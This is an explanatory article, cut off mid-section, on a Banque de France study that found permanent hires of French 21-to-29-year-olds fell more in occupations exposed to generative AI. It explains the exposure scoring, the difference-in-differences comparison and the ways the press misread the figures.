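# Generative AI and young people's permanent hires in France: the Banque de France study of October 2026

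## What the Banque de France reported in October 2026

On 8 October 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, published a study of how hiring in more than 1,500 occupations in France has changed since the launch of ChatGPT. It found that from November 2022 to March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap of 20.8 percentage points. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) quotes these figures and adds that the gap shrinks with age.

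Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code after training on very large amounts of existing material. An occupation counts as exposed when such software could perform or help with many of its tasks, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, interpreters, translators and journalists are among the most exposed, while jobs that depend on physical presence or direct human contact are less exposed.

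The dividing date is November 2022 because the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th of that month. Programs that write text existed before then, but mostly researchers and programmers used them. ChatGPT made one available free to anybody through a chat window, so economists can use the same date to compare hiring before and after in all occupations. Firms took years to adopt the technology, though. Genre and Parpais found in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms that, by early 2026, two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions. If the technology is behind the fall in hires, the fall should have built up over those years, whereas a sudden drop in December 2022 would point to another cause.

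The unemployment gap between young workers and everyone else in OECD countries began widening before the rise of ChatGPT and its rivals, according to the OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026), and current evidence does not show that AI is responsible. The French data start in January 2019, nearly four years before the dividing date of November 2022, so they can be used to check for a prior trend, meaning a difference between the compared groups that was already developing before that date.

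### A blog post and a policy paper

The study appeared as post No. 463 of *Eco Notepad*, a Banque de France blog that presents the Bank's research and economic expertise to students, professionals, journalists and academics. The economists Antonin Bergeaud, Antoine Bertheau, Simon Bunel, Oscar Degos and Marco G. Palladino wrote it as a joint project of the Bank and the LIFT laboratory (*Laboratoire de l'innovation et du futur du travail*, the laboratory for innovation and the future of work) at HEC Paris, a business school. LIFT also issued a companion text, LIFT Policy Paper 2026-02.

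Opinions on the blog are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the position of the Banque de France, the Eurosystem (the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro countries) or the authors' employers. Post No. 463 is neither an official statistic nor a statement of policy. Some newspapers credited the finding to "the Banque de France", which published the post but has not adopted an official view that AI is reducing young people's hires.

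Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises* (post No. 451 in the same series, dated 28 May), compared survey answers from firms in twelve euro-area countries. French firms reported markedly lower adoption of AI than their peers, and neither firm size nor sector mix explained the difference. The large exposure gap therefore comes from a country where firms have been comparatively slow to adopt AI. AI could still explain the gap, since adoption in the most exposed occupations may be well above the average, but the link between exposure and actual use needs to be checked.

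### Three results

In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Endings of permanent contracts have also fallen. Total employment at firms that report intensive AI use does not clearly differ from that at other firms. They conclude that the first changes appear more in people joining and leaving firms than in any visible fall in the number of employees.

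These sentences describe a difference between groups of occupations. AI is one possible explanation for that difference, but none of them is a claim that AI caused the fall in hires.

The Banque de France's English page for *Generative AI* uses the word "terminations" for contract endings, which many readers will take to mean dismissals. The French word is *fins* ("ends"), and a permanent contract can end through resignation, dismissal, mutual agreement or an unsuccessful trial period. A fall in endings could therefore mean fewer dismissals, fewer resignations or some of each.

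The English version says the employment levels of the two groups of firms "do not differ significantly". An economist will read this as a statistical claim that the difference is too small, given the noise in the data, to rule out chance. The French page, the Banque de France's *IA générative*, uses the plainer "ne s'écarte pas nettement", roughly "does not clearly depart from". On either wording, the researchers saw no clear difference, but they did not show that the difference is zero. Noise in the data could hide a modest effect on total employment.

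### Permanent and fixed-term contracts

A permanent contract, or CDI (*contrat à durée indéterminée*), is one of the two main kinds of employment contract in France. It has no end date and is the normal form of employment under the Labour Code. It usually starts with a trial period of a few months, during which either side can end it with little formality. After that, the employee can still resign, but the employer needs a "real and serious" reason to dismiss them, must follow a set procedure and usually owes notice and severance pay.

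A fixed-term contract, or CDD (*contrat à durée déterminée*), has a set end date. Employers may use one only for reasons listed in the Labour Code, such as replacing an absent employee, covering a temporary rise in activity or doing seasonal work, and in most cases for no longer than 18 months, including renewals. Before its end date, a CDD is harder to break than a permanent contract. Once that date arrives, the employer needs no reason to let the person go, but generally pays a bonus of 10% of the wages earned.

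When a firm hires someone permanently, it expects to have work for them for years. An employer who cannot tell how AI will affect junior tasks therefore has a reason to delay such hires, even if the software has not yet replaced anybody. A speaker at a 2026 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, similarly argued that firms naturally begin by limiting their hires while a technology is immature. The speaker added that the early data on young people's employment were contested.

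For young people, the type of contract also affects access to housing. Private landlords, and the insurers who cover them against unpaid rent, commonly want a tenant with a permanent contract (CDI) and a completed trial period. Banks tend to look for the same in at least one borrower when a couple applies for a mortgage. No law requires this, but they use the contract to judge whether an income will last. Someone on successive fixed-term contracts may earn as much as someone with a CDI and still need a parent to guarantee the rent. The OECD notes that young people often hold fixed-term contracts, and they are usually among the first affected by a slowdown.

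"Permanent" describes the legal form of a contract, and people do leave permanent jobs. The French research centre Céreq (2026) followed young people who entered the labour market in 2017. Of those in work in March 2020, 58% had a permanent contract, and 24% of these no longer had one three years later. Céreq also found that, in the population as a whole, endings of permanent contracts were rising before the pandemic, rose faster after it, and by 2023 exceeded their pre-2020 level. November 2022 therefore fell in a period when people were leaving permanent jobs unusually often. Firms that lose more people also have more jobs to fill, so some of the later decline in both endings and hires may be a return to more usual levels.

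The headline figures cover only permanent contracts (CDIs). If a firm began offering young recruits fixed-term contracts (CDDs) instead, the figures would show a fall in its hires even if it recruited as many people as before. Those recruits would be worse off, but they would still have jobs.

### Hires, endings and total employment

Most misreadings of the study come from mixing up three quantities. Hires are the contracts that begin in a period, and contract endings are the permanent contracts that end in it. Both are flows, which means that one counts them over a month or a year. Total employment is the number of people in work at a given moment. It rises by the hires and falls by the endings:

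total employment at the end of the year = total employment at the start + hires − endings

Suppose a firm has 1,000 permanent employees, and in a normal year 100 people join and 100 leave. Hires then fall by 28% and contract endings by 23%, the rounded declines that Le Monde Informatique gives for 21-to-29-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. A second firm starts at the same size but is growing, with 100 hires and 80 endings in a normal year.

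| | Hires in the year | Endings in the year | Employees at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady firm, normal year | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Steady firm, after the declines | 72 | 77 | 995 |
| Growing firm, normal year | 100 | 80 | 1,020 |
| Growing firm, after the declines | 72 | 62 | 1,010 |

In the steady firm, hires are down by more than a quarter and the workforce is down by half of one percent. In the growing firm, the workforce still grows, but more slowly. In either case, young people looking for work find 28 fewer openings. To know whether the number of young people in permanent jobs rose or fell, one therefore needs the initial numbers of hires and job endings as well as the two percentages.

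Job changes also complicate the figures, because each one counts as both a job ending and a hire. When a 27-year-old analyst moves from one bank to another, both counts rise by one and total employment stays the same. If the analyst stays, both counts are one lower, but nobody is out of work. Part of the fall in hires could therefore come from young employees staying in their jobs. This would mostly hurt people without jobs, such as new graduates, because fewer departures mean fewer vacancies.

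The result on total employment also comes from a different comparison than the result on hires. For hires, the researchers compared occupations by what AI could do in them, and looked at people in their twenties. For total employment, they compared firms by how much AI the firms say they use, and counted employees of every age. A firm can use AI intensively and still employ mostly people in occupations with little exposure, and young recruits are a small part of most workforces. Young people's employment in translation, for example, could have shrunk even though total employment at AI-using firms looks similar to that at other firms. The lack of a clear difference between firms is evidence against large overall job losses at the heaviest users so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the young people to whom the 28.3% refers.

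Press coverage quickly blurred these quantities. The study estimated about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the most exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's headline, "75,000 fewer CDIs a year for young people", was close to what the researchers measured. The technology site Clubic went further, claiming in the headline of *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (Rahmoune, 2026) that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent contracts a year. That wording presents AI as the established cause and suggests that people lost contracts they already held. The 75,000 are permanent hires that did not take place. Lost contracts would be counted among contract endings, which fell in the same occupations.

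## Scoring occupations by their exposure to generative AI

The researchers sorted occupations into two groups before comparing hires, and the figures of 28.3% and 7.5% each describe one group. France has no official list of jobs that generative AI can do, so they made their own by scoring occupations on their tasks. The exposure gap of 20.8 points depends partly on how they scored them.

### From tasks to a ranking

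The researchers started from ROME (*répertoire opérationnel des métiers et des emplois*), a catalogue that France Travail, the French public employment service, maintains to match jobseekers with vacancies. For each occupation, it lists what people do and what they need to know. Rating the tasks of the more than 1,500 occupations in the study by hand would be a lot of work for a team of experts, so the researchers used a language model, the kind of software that underlies ChatGPT.

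According to Le Monde Informatique, the model assessed how well AI could carry out different tasks, taking into account the expertise a task requires, whether someone must be physically present and how important human contact is. Physical presence is the simplest factor, since software can explain how to change a dressing but cannot do it. Human contact depends more on what people will accept. A chatbot could tell a family about a diagnosis, but few hospitals would let it. Expertise could raise or lower a rating, because language models do well at some tasks that take people years to learn, such as drafting a contract, but someone with that training may still have to check the draft.

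Beyond these three headings, Le Monde Informatique does not report the instructions given to the model, the weights or the cut-offs between groups. Anyone who wants to check the score needs all of these, and the companion LIFT policy paper is the natural place to look.

A made-up example shows why expertise, presence and contact matter. A translator and a care assistant have four tasks each, and every task has two invented numbers between 0 and 1. The first rates what software could do if only the content of the task counted. The second is the share of that rating that remains after allowing for expertise, presence and contact. Multiplying the two gives the task score.

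| Occupation | Task | What software could do | Share left after allowances | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Draft a translation | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Translator | Research terminology | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Translator | Revise a draft for accuracy and style | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Translator | Discuss wording and deadlines with clients | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Care assistant | Help patients wash and dress | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
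| Care assistant | Talk with patients and reassure them | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Care assistant | Watch for changes in a patient's condition | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Care assistant | Write up notes on the day's care | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The translator's task scores average 0.67 and the care assistant's 0.25. Without the allowances, the averages would be 0.75 and 0.48, so the care assistant's measured exposure would nearly double.

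A simple average also gives writing notes the same weight as washing and dressing patients, which takes far more of the day. Suppose the care assistant spends half the day washing and dressing patients, a fifth talking with them, a fifth watching them and a tenth writing notes. Weighting the tasks by time cuts the score from 0.25 to 0.12. ROME does not record how many hours each task takes, so the researchers had to weight tasks equally or get weights from another source.

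Translators rank above care assistants on every version of the exposure score. The choices made in building the score matter more for occupations nearer the middle, such as pharmacists and estate agents, whose work mixes paperwork with personal contact.

The last step is to rank the occupations by score and divide them into groups. These groups show relative exposure, so there would be a "most exposed" group even if AI could do very little, and people in the least exposed group may still use AI for some of their work.

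The cut-offs can also change the size of the exposure gap. If the fall in hires grew steadily along the ranking, from 5% in the least exposed occupation to 30% in the most exposed, and every occupation had the same number of hires, the gap would be 12.5 points between the top and bottom halves, 20 points between the top and bottom fifths, and 22.5 points between the top and bottom tenths. Anyone comparing the French gap of 20.8 points with a gap from another study therefore needs to know how much of the ranking each "most exposed" group covers.

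French employers report a new recruit's occupation using the PCS, a classification by the statistics institute INSEE with fewer than 500 detailed categories. The researchers probably also converted the ROME scores to the PCS, since several of the study's most exposed occupations have the names of PCS categories. If so, a category that covers several ROME occupations would get something like their average score, and a highly exposed speciality could go unnoticed within a broader, less exposed category.

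### The most exposed occupations

Besides interpreters, translators and journalists, Le Monde Informatique's list of highly exposed occupations includes word-processing operators and professionals who carry out economic, financial or commercial studies. These jobs differ widely in pay and education, from word-processing operators, who need no degree, to economic analysts, who usually have a master's. But they all consist mostly of taking in and producing text or figures, which is what language models do best.

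Word-processing operators were disappearing long before ChatGPT, because office workers learned to type their own documents. An occupation with a high exposure score may therefore have been declining before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is one reason to check for a prior trend.

Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports a ranking by economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France, the institutions behind the October study. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff rank first. About 4.5 million French employees are in the most exposed jobs. Nearly 63% of them are women, compared with 49.5% of all employees, so a female employee is about 1.7 times as likely as a male employee to hold one of these jobs.

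It is unclear whether this ranking uses the same score as the October study. That is plausible because the two publications involve the same institutions and appeared close together, but the occupations Loupia ranks first differ from those Le Monde Informatique lists. The difference could be due to how the occupations were ranked or grouped. Interpreters and word-processing operators are small occupations that can have very high scores. Accounting and secretarial staff are much more numerous, so they would come first in a ranking by number of employees or in one that combines occupations into large families.

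The 28.3% is a fall in hires, so it can't be applied to the 4.5 million, who are people in work, even if the score is the same. The 63% also doesn't show that young women have lost more openings than young men, because that would require data on hires by sex.

### Other ways to measure exposure

Many exposure studies build on a rubric that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published in 2023 in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took the tasks of about 1,000 American occupations from O\*NET, the US counterpart of ROME, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task counted as directly exposed if a chat window was enough, and fell into a second class if someone would first have to build software around the model. All other tasks counted as unexposed.

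Their middle estimate for an occupation is the share of directly exposed tasks plus half the share of tasks in the second class, which need additional software. If four of an occupation's ten tasks are directly exposed and three are in the second class, its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Leaving out the second class would give 0.4, and counting it in full would give 0.7. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks so the researchers could compare their answers.

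The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) still used this measure in August 2026 to sort American workers by exposure. One advantage of its age is that its creators could not have known how hiring would later change. But they were judging the technology of early 2023, and they asked about time saved. A task can therefore count as exposed even if customers insist on dealing with a person, a preference the French score is meant to take into account.

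Antonin Bergeaud, who co-wrote the October study, applied exposure to the French socio-professional classification in a 2024 HEC working paper. *Generative AI and Jobs*, an article from the executive education publisher IEDP, lists this paper together with a 2023 study by the International Labour Organization (ILO).

The ILO researchers had GPT-4 score tasks from 0 to 1, then looked at the average and spread of the scores within each occupation. If nearly all of an occupation's tasks score high, AI might take over most of the job. If a few score high and the others low, AI is more likely to help with part of the job while a person does the rest. The average alone can hide this difference, because two occupations can both average 0.5, one with every task scoring 0.5 and the other with half scoring 1 and half scoring 0.

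The results can also differ greatly when researchers start from abilities instead of tasks. El Español's *Los empleos y habilidades más expuestos al impacto de la IA* (2026) reports a ranking by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, with doctors, technicians and managers at the top. An earlier JRC measure, published by Tolan and colleagues in 2021, linked work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities and then to the areas in which AI research was most active. A method like this tends to rank doctors high because diagnosis takes a lot of reasoning and memory. The French score would rank them lower because their work requires physical presence and human contact. The two rankings may therefore differ because they measure different things, and not because they rest on different views of what AI can do.

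Researchers can also measure what people actually use AI for. Bada (2026), in *800 métiers passés au crible*, describes Google's analysis of nearly 15 million conversations with its assistant Gemini. People used AI for at least one task in 68% of occupations, but for only 21% of tasks overall.

Scores based on observed use avoid guessing what AI could do, but they have other problems. Google's data cover only its own product, and a request to translate a letter could come from a translator or from someone writing to a landlord. Firms also choose how much to use AI, partly in response to their hiring. A firm that cannot find enough accountants may turn to AI instead. Heavy use would then coincide with few hires without causing them. A score based only on tasks avoids this problem, but it can rank an occupation as highly exposed even if hardly anyone in it uses AI.

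None of these rankings shows by itself how many jobs are exposed, because that depends on the cutoff chosen. The DG Trésor, the French Treasury, charted the estimated percentage of jobs exposed to AI, drawing on *Emploi et IA générative* (2025), a review of economic studies on the subject by Unédic, the body that manages French unemployment insurance. Such percentages can vary enormously with the definition used. The ILO study found that AI could automate about 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries, while the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed, including jobs in which AI would mainly help the worker.

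### How a score can mislead

The French definition covers both tasks that AI can perform and tasks it can assist, which can have opposite effects on hiring. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of an occupation's work. The same output then takes 25% fewer hours, so a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer people. But the same staff could also produce a third more. If lower prices or faster delivery brought in that many more orders, the firm would need as many people as before, and if they brought in even more, it would have to hire. The exposure score is the same in each case. The Stanford researchers deal with this by looking separately at occupations where people use AI more to complement workers.

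When a language model is the rater, its ratings can change with the wording of the instructions, and they partly reflect what people have written about AI, including older lists of exposed jobs. Hindsight is a more serious risk, because a recent model's training text may well include articles about translators losing work since 2023. If the model rates translation as highly exposed partly because of such articles, the score already contains some of the fall in hires that it should help to explain. The researchers could test for this by repeating the analysis with the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues. If the exposure gap stayed about the same, hindsight could not be the main reason for it. Having people rate a sample of tasks, and running a second model on the full list, would show how much the ranking depends on the rater.

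Scores also become outdated as AI improves, so no single set of ratings can describe what AI could do throughout the period from ChatGPT's launch to March 2026. At the Assemblée nationale hearing in 2026, a speaker cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate between 17% and 30% of people's workload. The estimate dates from before agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, and the speaker called such figures contestable. Progress affects a ranking less than a percentage of this kind, because the order stays the same if AI improves equally at everything. But AI has improved unevenly. Early chatbots could suggest a few lines of code, while current agents can complete whole programming projects, so a programmer's place in the ranking depends on the year of the rating.

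Random mistakes in the scores make the exposure gap look smaller. Suppose hires really fell by 28% in highly exposed occupations and by 8% in the least exposed ones, but a tenth of the hires in each group belong in the other. The measured falls would then be 26% and 10%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more worrying. If the model gives high scores to office jobs in general, including those in which AI is of little use, the gap would partly reflect whatever else has happened to office hiring.

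### Exposure and remote work

This is hard to avoid even with accurate ratings, because most tasks that language models handle well are done at a computer. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) emphasizes this overlap, listing writing, data processing, administration, coding and customer support as work that people can do remotely and that language models do best. It also claims that the Banque de France study shows a direct link between remote work, the spread of AI and the fall in recruitment.

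Many jobs exposed to generative AI can also be done remotely, but the Banque de France abstract contains no finding about remote workers. A headline that translates as "Remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI" therefore goes beyond what the Bank reported. The study compares hiring by occupation, so it cannot show whether an accountant who works from home is more at risk than one who goes to the office every day.

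Exposed jobs are often remote jobs partly because of how exposure is scored. The model took account of whether a task requires physical presence, so jobs that people can do from anywhere get higher scores, other things being equal. Because of this overlap, anything else that reduced hiring in office jobs after 2022, such as a correction after the boom in technology hiring, could look like an effect of AI.

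Comparing occupations that have high exposure or remote work, but not both, would help separate their effects. Psychologists who see patients by video can work from home, but their exposure should be fairly low because their work depends on human contact. Counter clerks in a town hall have to work on site, but much of their work is answering routine questions and filling in forms. If hires of young people had fallen among the clerks but not the psychologists, exposure would be the better explanation, while the opposite result would point to remote work. However, few occupations are like these two, since most at the top of the ranking are office jobs and most at the bottom have to be done on site.

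## Comparing young people's permanent hires before and after ChatGPT

The researchers compared how many young people employers hired in each exposure group before and after November 2022. According to Le Monde Informatique, they used administrative records of labour movements from January 2019 to March 2026. That gives 47 months through November 2022 and 40 months after it.

### The hiring records

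The source is very probably the MMO (*mouvements de main-d'œuvre*, "labour movements"), a dataset that Dares, the French labour ministry's statistics service, builds from payroll declarations. Employers file a declaration every month for each employee, giving the person's age and occupation, the type of contract, and the contract's start and end dates. The state uses the same declarations to calculate social contributions and benefit rights, so firms cannot opt out.

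The result is close to a full count of hires. INSEE's labour force survey interviews only a sample of households, which in any one quarter might include just a few people in their twenties who have recently started as translators. Job advertisements are another common source, but a single advertisement may lead to no hires or to ten.

The standard MMO series cover private employers but exclude farms, temp agency placements, and households that employ someone directly. If the study has the same coverage, its hires in the least exposed occupations include care assistants at private nursing homes but not home helps employed by elderly people themselves. Civil servants are also excluded, and they include most schoolteachers and many hospital nurses.

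The records count contracts, so one person can appear several times. A 24-year-old who leaves a permanent job during the trial period and finds another two months later counts as two hires. Many young people in France also start on a fixed-term contract with an employer who later makes them permanent. Whether that change counts as a permanent hire depends on how the researchers processed the records, and it could affect the comparison if employers now take longer to make young people permanent.

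### Why a single month is a poor guide

Hiring varies over the year, partly because many graduates start work in September and firms often wait for a new budget in January. A raw comparison of November 2022 with March 2026 would therefore mix any lasting change with the usual difference between November and March. If hires are normally 10% higher in March than in November, a true fall of 28% would look like a fall of about 21%.

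Economists usually remove the seasonal pattern or average over several months, then set the base month to 100 so that groups of different sizes fit on one chart. The choice of average affects what "November 2022" means. An average of the previous twelve months covers December 2021 to November 2022, entirely before ChatGPT could have affected hiring, while an average centred on November includes some months after the launch. Averaging also blurs the timing. If hires suddenly dropped by 20%, a twelve-month average would take a year to show the whole drop. In the companion LIFT paper, how much readers can infer from the month when two lines on a chart begin to separate therefore depends on the averaging method.

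### The fall among people aged 21 to 29

Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of 21-to-29-year-olds fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. These falls average about 9.5% and 2.3% a year.

Employers in the most exposed occupations were still making about 72 permanent hires of young people for every 100 they had made before ChatGPT. Atlantico's *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (2026), which introduces an interview with co-author Antoine Bertheau, has a heading to the effect that AI no longer hires the young, which is a large exaggeration. The introduction below it more carefully describes a labour market that is freezing for new entrants, without a wave of layoffs.

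A shrinking population does not explain the falls. French births were higher in the early 2000s than in the mid-1990s, so the number of people in their twenties was, if anything, growing slightly.

The percentages also depend on whether one compares a group's total hires or averages the changes across its occupations. Suppose a group has two occupations. Accounting goes from 900 hires to 700, a fall of 22%, and translation from 100 to 40, a fall of 60%. Total hires fall by 26%, but the average of the two falls is 41%. The reported figures appear to be changes in totals, which are also needed to estimate a number of missing hires, such as the study's 75,000 a year. If so, the 28.3% mostly reflects large occupations and barely reflects small ones such as interpreters or word-processing operators, however exposed they are.

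The 28.3% fall for the most exposed group may also include occupations where hiring grew. The OECD notes that AI-related hiring is increasing, and some of those jobs, such as building software around language models, are in highly exposed occupations. If hiring grew in some of the group's occupations, it must have fallen by more than 28.3% in others.

### Three ways to state the same difference

Three different numbers describe how hires in the most exposed occupations changed, and they are easy to confuse.

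| Question about hires in the most exposed occupations | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far have they fallen since November 2022? | 100 − 71.7 | 28.3% |
| How much larger is their fall than the fall in the least exposed occupations? | 28.3 − 7.5 | 20.8 points |
| How far are they below the level they would have reached with the smaller fall? | 1 − 71.7 / 92.5 | 22.5% |

For a young person looking for work in these occupations, the 28.3% fall is the most important figure, because there are fewer openings whatever the reason. But hires also fell by 7.5% in the least exposed occupations, where generative AI can do little of the work. If that reflects a general slowdown that hit both groups equally, about a quarter of the 28.3% fall is unrelated to exposure, and attributing the whole fall to AI would overstate AI's effect.

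The exposure gap of 20.8 points excludes the shared part of the change. Each point is 1% of the November 2022 level, so the gap equals 20.8 hires a month for every 100 made that month.

The 22.5% is the same 20.8 hires as a share of the 92.5 that would have taken place if the most exposed occupations had followed the least exposed. If employers made 10,000 permanent hires a month in the most exposed occupations in November 2022, they would be making 7,170 by March 2026. Had hires fallen by only 7.5%, as in the least exposed occupations, the number would be 9,250, so 2,080 hires are missing, or 22.5% of the expected number. This is the figure behind a statement such as "hires are more than a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been", and it is right only if the least exposed occupations are a good guide to what would otherwise have happened.

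The gap in points and the shortfall in percent are close here because hires in the least exposed occupations changed so little. In a deep recession, the two figures could be far apart. If hires had fallen by 50% in the least exposed occupations and by 70.8% in the most exposed, the gap would still be 20.8 points, but hires in the most exposed occupations would be almost 42% lower than if they had also fallen by 50%. This matters for comparisons with other countries because some studies report points and others percentages.

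### Older recruits

Journal du Net quotes a gap of 3.8 points for older recruits, so the gap for all ages together must be smaller than 20.8 points. Le Monde Informatique gives the 28% figure without the age group, both in a photo caption and in the text below it, so a hurried reader could mistake it for the fall in all permanent hires.

The 3.8-point gap could arise whether employers hired more or fewer older people. Hires of older recruits could have fallen by 10% in the most exposed occupations and by 6.2% in the least exposed, or risen by 2% and 5.8% respectively.

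The age difference helps to rule out some other causes. If demand for accountants had dropped because there were fewer new companies, accounting firms would have needed fewer recruits of every age, and the gap should have been similar for a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old. Subtracting the older group's gap from the younger group's leaves 17 points that such a shock cannot easily explain.

AI could produce this pattern if it is best at the work that firms give to beginners. For example, a junior analyst collects figures and writes a first draft, and a senior analyst decides whether it makes sense and discusses it with the client. Software that writes the first draft would reduce the need for junior analysts before senior ones.

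But ordinary slowdowns also hurt young people more. When a firm can afford one post instead of three, it may well choose someone who needs no training. If a slowdown hit office work harder than other work, it could create a large gap among people in their twenties and a small one among older recruits, even if AI had no effect. The age pattern is therefore evidence against causes that affect all recruits to an occupation equally, but much weaker evidence against a slump in office hiring.

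Firms may also have hired experienced people instead of juniors. If AI made a senior lawyer more productive, a law firm might hire a second senior and no trainee. AI would then have increased hires of older people, which would partly explain why the gap is small at older ages, and the 17 points would include that increase as well as the fall in young people's hires.

### The logic of the comparison

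Economists call this design difference-in-differences. They take the change over time in a group that the event should have affected and subtract the change in a group that it should have affected less. Measuring the change within each group removes fixed differences between them, such as shops always hiring more people than translation agencies. Subtracting one change from the other removes whatever moved both groups equally, such as interest rates or the number of school leavers.

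Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes a study of Norway that used the same approach. The researchers compared young workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI before and after it became available to many more people.

The method's main assumption is that, without generative AI, hires in the two groups would have changed in the same proportion. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers look for indirect evidence, above all whether hires in the two groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. They also need a base month that was not unusual for either group.

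The comparison is also valid only if hiring in the least exposed occupations is unaffected by what happens in the most exposed ones, which is doubtful for young people. A graduate who cannot find a job as a market analyst may take one managing a shop. This adds a hire to a less exposed occupation, so the change the researchers want to measure also raises the comparison level. If 3 of the 92.5 hires in the least exposed group came about this way, the comparison level without them would be 89.5. The gap would shrink from 20.8 points to 17.8, and the shortfall from 22.5% to 19.9%.

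If firms that save money with AI expand and recruit more drivers and technicians, the gap overstates the loss of openings in exposed occupations. It understates the loss if AI also reduced some hiring in the least exposed group, for example of warehouse workers who do a lot of paperwork. The comparison measures how one group did relative to the other, so it cannot show how many young people French employers would have hired in total without AI.

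### Chance and controls

The published gap of 20.8 is the difference between the two falls (28.3 minus 7.5), with no further adjustment for industry, region or firm size. The Bank's summary of the Banque de France post does not give a margin of error for the gap.

Judging whether exposure explains the gap requires a margin of error, even though the records cover nearly every hire, because hires in an occupation also rise and fall for reasons specific to that occupation, such as a new law on auditing or a bad year for newspapers. These changes would mostly cancel out if each group contained thousands of small occupations, but they may not if a few large occupations account for most of the hires. The margin of error therefore depends more on the number of occupations, and how unequal they are in size, than on the very large number of contracts.

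One way to judge whether a 20-point gap is unusual is to divide the occupations into two groups at random many times and count how often a gap that large appears. Another is to check how much the gap grew over earlier periods of the same length, but the French data allow little of this because the 47 months up to November 2022 barely cover one 40-month period, which includes the 2020 lockdowns.

To add controls, economists usually estimate a regression, which in its simplest form looks like this:

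log(hires in an occupation in a month) = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposed and after November 2022) + error

The occupation effect accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and the month effect accounts for whatever moved all of them in a given month. β is the extra change in exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones, after ChatGPT's release. Researchers can replace the single month effect with a separate one for each industry, to compare an accountant at a construction company with a bricklayer in the same industry instead of with a waiter. If β stayed about the same, a slump in particular industries could not be the main reason for the gap.

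Because the equation uses logarithms, a shortfall of 22.5% corresponds to a β of about −0.25. But β is an average over all the months after November 2022, while the 22.5% is for March 2026 alone. If the gap widened gradually, a regression on the same data would give a smaller shortfall without contradicting the 22.5% figure.

### The path in between and the middle of the ranking

The total shortfall in young people's hires depends on when the gap of 20.8 points opened, which the two endpoints don't show. With a starting level of 100 hires a month, about 830 hires would be missing over the 40 months if the gap had opened immediately and stayed the same, about 430 if it had widened steadily, and about 210 if it had opened all at once ten months before the end. Le Monde Informatique describes the labour market as closing gradually to young people in exposed occupations, which fits the slow spread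 of AI through French firms.

Occupations in the middle of the ranking offer another way to test whether exposure reduces hires. If it does, their hires should have fallen by more than 7.5% and less than 28.3%, with larger falls in more exposed occupations. Such a steady pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance. If hires in the middle fell by only 7% or 8%, the result would depend on the top group alone, and the next step would be to find out which occupations in it had changed so much. A fall of 30% in the middle would be hard to explain by AI exposure, because the largest losses would then be in occupations where AI can do only some of the work.

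### Work outside permanent contracts

Dares found that fixed-term contracts made up 87% of hires in France in 2017, excluding temporary agency work. Many last less than a month, so they provide a much smaller share of the work. To test fairly whether firms have replaced permanent posts with temporary ones, the researchers would need to count fixed-term contracts of six months or more, which are the realistic substitute for a first permanent job.

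Apprenticeships are another route. France had about 300,000 new apprenticeship contracts in 2018 and more than 850,000 in 2023, after the government began paying employers generous bonuses. Most of the growth came from students in higher education, who often train in office jobs such as accounting, marketing and human resources. Apprenticeship contracts are usually fixed-term, so most do not count as permanent hires. An accounting firm that takes on an apprentice each year may no longer need a junior employee, which would reduce permanent hires with or without AI. The firm may also keep the apprentice on permanently afterwards, which would increase permanent hires.

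The figures exclude interns, because French law does not treat an internship as an employment contract. A student may intern at the same organisation for at most six months per academic year, but a firm can take on one intern after another, subject to a waiting period. If employers offered internships instead of first jobs, young people would do some of the same work for much less money, and the data would show only the lost permanent hires.

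Self-employed people are missing too, which matters especially for translators, most of whom work freelance. A publisher can stop sending work to freelancers without dismissing anybody, so AI may have reduced freelancers' income long before it changed the number of translators with permanent contracts. But a company could also stop hiring translators and pay freelancers to correct machine translations. Permanent hires would then fall by more than the work available to young translators.

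## Contract endings and the figure of 75,000 fewer hires

Fewer young people's permanent contracts are ending as well. Among people aged 21 to 29, endings fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique. This 17-point difference is nearly as large as the 20.8-point exposure gap in hires. Mass layoffs in exposed occupations would normally have increased endings, so the fall is evidence against such layoffs, though its strength depends on which kinds of ending fell.

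### Resignations, dismissals and other endings

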